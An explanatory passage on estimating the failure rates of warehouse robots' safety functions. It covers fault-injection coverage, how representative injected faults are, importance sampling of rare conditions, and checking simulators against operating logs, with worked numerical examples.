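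Engineers can make the list of faults shorter and more complete by describing effects instead of causes. A loose plug, a software crash and damp in the connector can all stop a brake controller from responding, and freezing the controller tests how the robot handles all three.

They can also compare the list with the faults recorded in operation. Suppose the robots recorded 60 minor faults of all kinds in six weeks, and 57 of them were already on the list. The best estimate is that 5 per cent of faults are missing from the list, though the data are compatible with up to about 12 per cent. Like the Good-Turing estimate, this figure does not show how the robot will respond to a missing fault.

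### Whether coverage carries over from tests to service

Even for a fault on the list, q can change between the test site and the warehouse. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analysed systems in which a checker looks for errors in a main program, much as a protective stop guards against navigation mistakes. They showed that coverage depends on both the mix of faults and the mix of tasks, and that a change in either could in principle move coverage to any value from 0 to 100 per cent. They consider the extremes unlikely but point out that reports of injection experiments usually contain no argument about how large the error might be.

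Multiplying averages can give a wrong answer even when every measurement is correct. Suppose the brake-controller fault behaves differently in two parts of the warehouse.

| Area | Share of hours | f, per hour | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hall | 90% | 0.5 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Cold store | 10% | 5.5 in 10,000 | 4% |

The average f over all hours is 1 in 10,000 and the average q is 0.58 per cent, so their product is 0.58 in a million. The true rate is 2.3 in a million, four times as high, because the fault arises most often where the robot handles it worst. If the cold store had fewer faults than the main hall, the product of the averages would be too high instead. Popov and Strigini found the same problem in their model. The direction of the error is unknown, so the product of two averages is not a cautious bound. Calculating f × q for each area and adding the results avoids this error,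 although each area then needs its own trials.

Repairs can also change coverage. Popov and Strigini describe a developer who fixes a bug that the checker always caught but accidentally introduces one that it misses. The main program may then fail less often even though the whole system fails more often. The value of q therefore needs to be checked again after the autumn update, even if nobody changed the protective stop.

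### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Some physical faults are easy to imitate. Popov and Strigini use the example of cosmic rays, which occasionally flip bits in a computer. Engineers can expose the computer to stronger radiation of the same kinds, distributed across it in the same way. Faults then occur more often, but the mix of faults stays the same. The measured coverage should therefore apply in service, unless the test radiation is so strong that a second fault occurs before the computer has dealt with the first.

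Software bugs are much harder to imitate, because nobody knows which ones remain in a finished product. In *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection*, Madeira, Costa and Vieira (2000) compared a set of real bugs with the faults that the injection tool Xception could produce. The tool could not reproduce about 44 per cent of the bugs.

Newer methods make small changes to the program itself, such as removing a condition. These changes can also be unrealistic, because ordinary testing would have caught many of them before release. *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment that put more than 40,000 such faults into a database system and ran its real test suite two million times. It concludes that 15 per cent of the faults would not realistically have escaped the tests. *On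 Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2013) reports a share as high as 72 per cent, from more than 3.8 million experiments on three systems, and proposes an automatic filter to remove such faults before the experiments. Bugs that every test catches are probably also easier for a safety function to detect, in which case leaving them in would make coverage look too high.

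Corrupting the data that passes between programs can understate the damage a real fault does. Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, studied three widely used software libraries and found that faults in the code corrupted more data than the usual injection of a wrong bit or byte. When a library returned an error code, it had almost always corrupted memory as well, so an engineer who injects only the error code tests a milder fault than the real one. The comparison is indirect because Lanzaro and colleagues used code changes modelled on field data in place of real bugs. They support this choice partly by citing an earlier study of one small safety-critical program, in which the errors caused by 12 real faults overlapped with those caused by 24 code changes.

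Collections of real robot bugs are small. *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark for tools that diagnose and repair robot software, lists one, RoboBugBench, with 33 defects. RoboDx injects faults into navigation software, so its developers control each fault. A robot maker can combine the two approaches by putting old bugs from its own records back into the current software and checking whether the safety functions catch them.

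Freezing the brake controller 299 times gives fairly good evidence about q, because the watchdog receives no signal from a frozen controller, whatever caused the freeze. If the engineers had inserted 299 bugs into the navigation software and the protective stop had caught them all, they could not be as confident that it would catch 99 per cent of the bugs already there, which might behave differently.

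### Testing rare conditions more often than they occur

Danger can also come from an unlucky moment. Suppose that on one trip in 10,000 the network drops just as a robot reaches a blind crossing, where it relies on a signal to give way. If engineers simulated trips at random, only one run in 10,000 would include this condition. With importance sampling, they test a rare condition much more often than it occurs and then weight the results to correct for the difference:

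weight = share of real trips / share of tests

They fill half of 1,000 simulated tests with the condition, and the robot fails in 20 of those 500. The condition makes up 0.0001 of real trips and 0.5 of the tests, so each failure has a weight of 0.0002. The estimated failure probability per trip is

20 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.000004

or 4 in a million. Allowing for chance in the 20 failures, the range is about 2.5 to 6 in a million. With random trips, the engineers would have needed about five million simulations to see 20 failures of this kind.

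The other 500 tests cover ordinary trips and have a weight of about 2 each, so one failure would add about 2,000 per million trips to the estimated failure rate. Even with no failures, the rule of three allows a rate of up to 6,000 per million ordinary trips. The operating log is much better evidence for these trips. At five trips per robot-hour, it contains 42,000 trips. If every dangerous failure would have appeared in the log, the upper limit is about 71 per million.

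### Searching for the conditions that cause failures

Engineers often do not know in advance which conditions to oversample. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) combine importance sampling with a search for those conditions. They begin with a set of starting conditions that a simplified model has classified as safe, such as the speeds and distances from which a car can stop in time. They then use a more realistic simulator to find how often the system fails when it starts in that set.

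A statistical model first learns where safe behaviour ends. It selects most new simulations near that boundary and a few at random, in case failures lie elsewhere. The researchers draw a region around the predicted failures and take a fraction α of the tests from it. The rest come from the operational profile, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α), and failures outside the region still have a chance to appear. After N tests, the upper bound on the failure probability is

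average + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where the average and the variance V are those of the weighted results, and 1 − β is the confidence level. Directing tests at the right region reduces V, and with it the middle term.

In their first case, a car must brake behind another and avoid hitting it for ten seconds. They calculated the safe set for braking at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that braked at only 3. According to 100 million random simulations, it crashed from 0.845 per cent of the starting conditions, all in a small region near the edge of the set. The gap between the bound and this value shrank in proportion to 1/√N with random sampling, where N is the number of tests, but roughly in proportion to 1/N with importance sampling. Ten times as many tests therefore narrowed the gap about threefold with random sampling and about tenfold with importance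 sampling.

In the second case, a simulated drone had to stay above 0.92 metres after the first second and below 1.5 metres for the full five seconds. The true failure probability was about 1.37 per cent. After a million tests, the upper bound on that probability was 1.38 per cent with importance sampling and 1.43 per cent with random sampling, both at 99.9999 per cent confidence. The gain was small because the region missed some failures, so Dietrich and colleagues took only 15 per cent of the tests from it.

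Both systems failed in about one case in 100, which is very frequent by the standards of robot safety. For much rarer failures, the last term of the bound is too large unless N is very large. At 95 per cent confidence, that term is at least 8.6/N even if no test fails, while the rule of three gives a bound of 3.0/N for the same number of random tests. A bound of one in a million would take at least 8.6 million simulations. The method is therefore most useful for accurately measuring the probability of failures that are common enough to find.

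The guarantee also holds only if the simulator reflects the real system well enough and the operational profile is appropriate, according to *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an account by DNV, the assurance company that employs one of the researchers. Dietrich and colleagues chose their profiles for convenience, with all starting conditions equally likely for the car and a truncated bell curve for the drone, but a warehouse operator would have to measure the profile for her own robots.

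### What the operating log contributes

The log is the natural source for those frequencies. Suppose the estimate of one trip in 10,000 for a dropped network at a blind crossing comes from four occurrences in the log's 42,000 trips. Four events are compatible with a true frequency between about 0.3 and 2.4 in 10,000, so the estimate of 4 failures in a million trips could be anywhere from 1 to 10 from this uncertainty alone. Narrowing that range would require a longer log, because more simulations would not improve the frequency estimate. If the operator had instead guessed a frequency that was ten times too low, the failure estimate would also be ten times too low, and the operator could not detect the error from the test results.

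Engineers can also use the log to convert a probability per trip or per demand into a rate per hour. At five trips an hour, 4 dangerous failures in a million trips means one in 50,000 robot-hours, or about three every two years for the ten robots. The count of demands can also help engineers decide what to test first. The bumper stop, which had no demands in six weeks, should be among the first functions tested.

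The engineers can use the operating log to find errors in the simulator. They can replay some of the 600 protective stops and compare the simulated stopping distances with the real ones. If the simulated robot needs 90 centimetres to brake and the real robots needed 110, the simulator makes the robots look safer than they are. A close match would be evidence that the simulator is accurate for ordinary trips, but the log contains too few dropped connections at blind crossings to check its accuracy in that situation.

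For that condition, the engineers need some trials at the fenced site. If the simulated failure rate of 4 per cent is right, 50 trials should produce about two failures. Suppose they produce eight. If the simulator were right, the chance of eight or more would be less than one in 1,000. The engineers should therefore use the measured rate of 16 per cent, which raises the estimate from 4 to 16 failures in a million trips.
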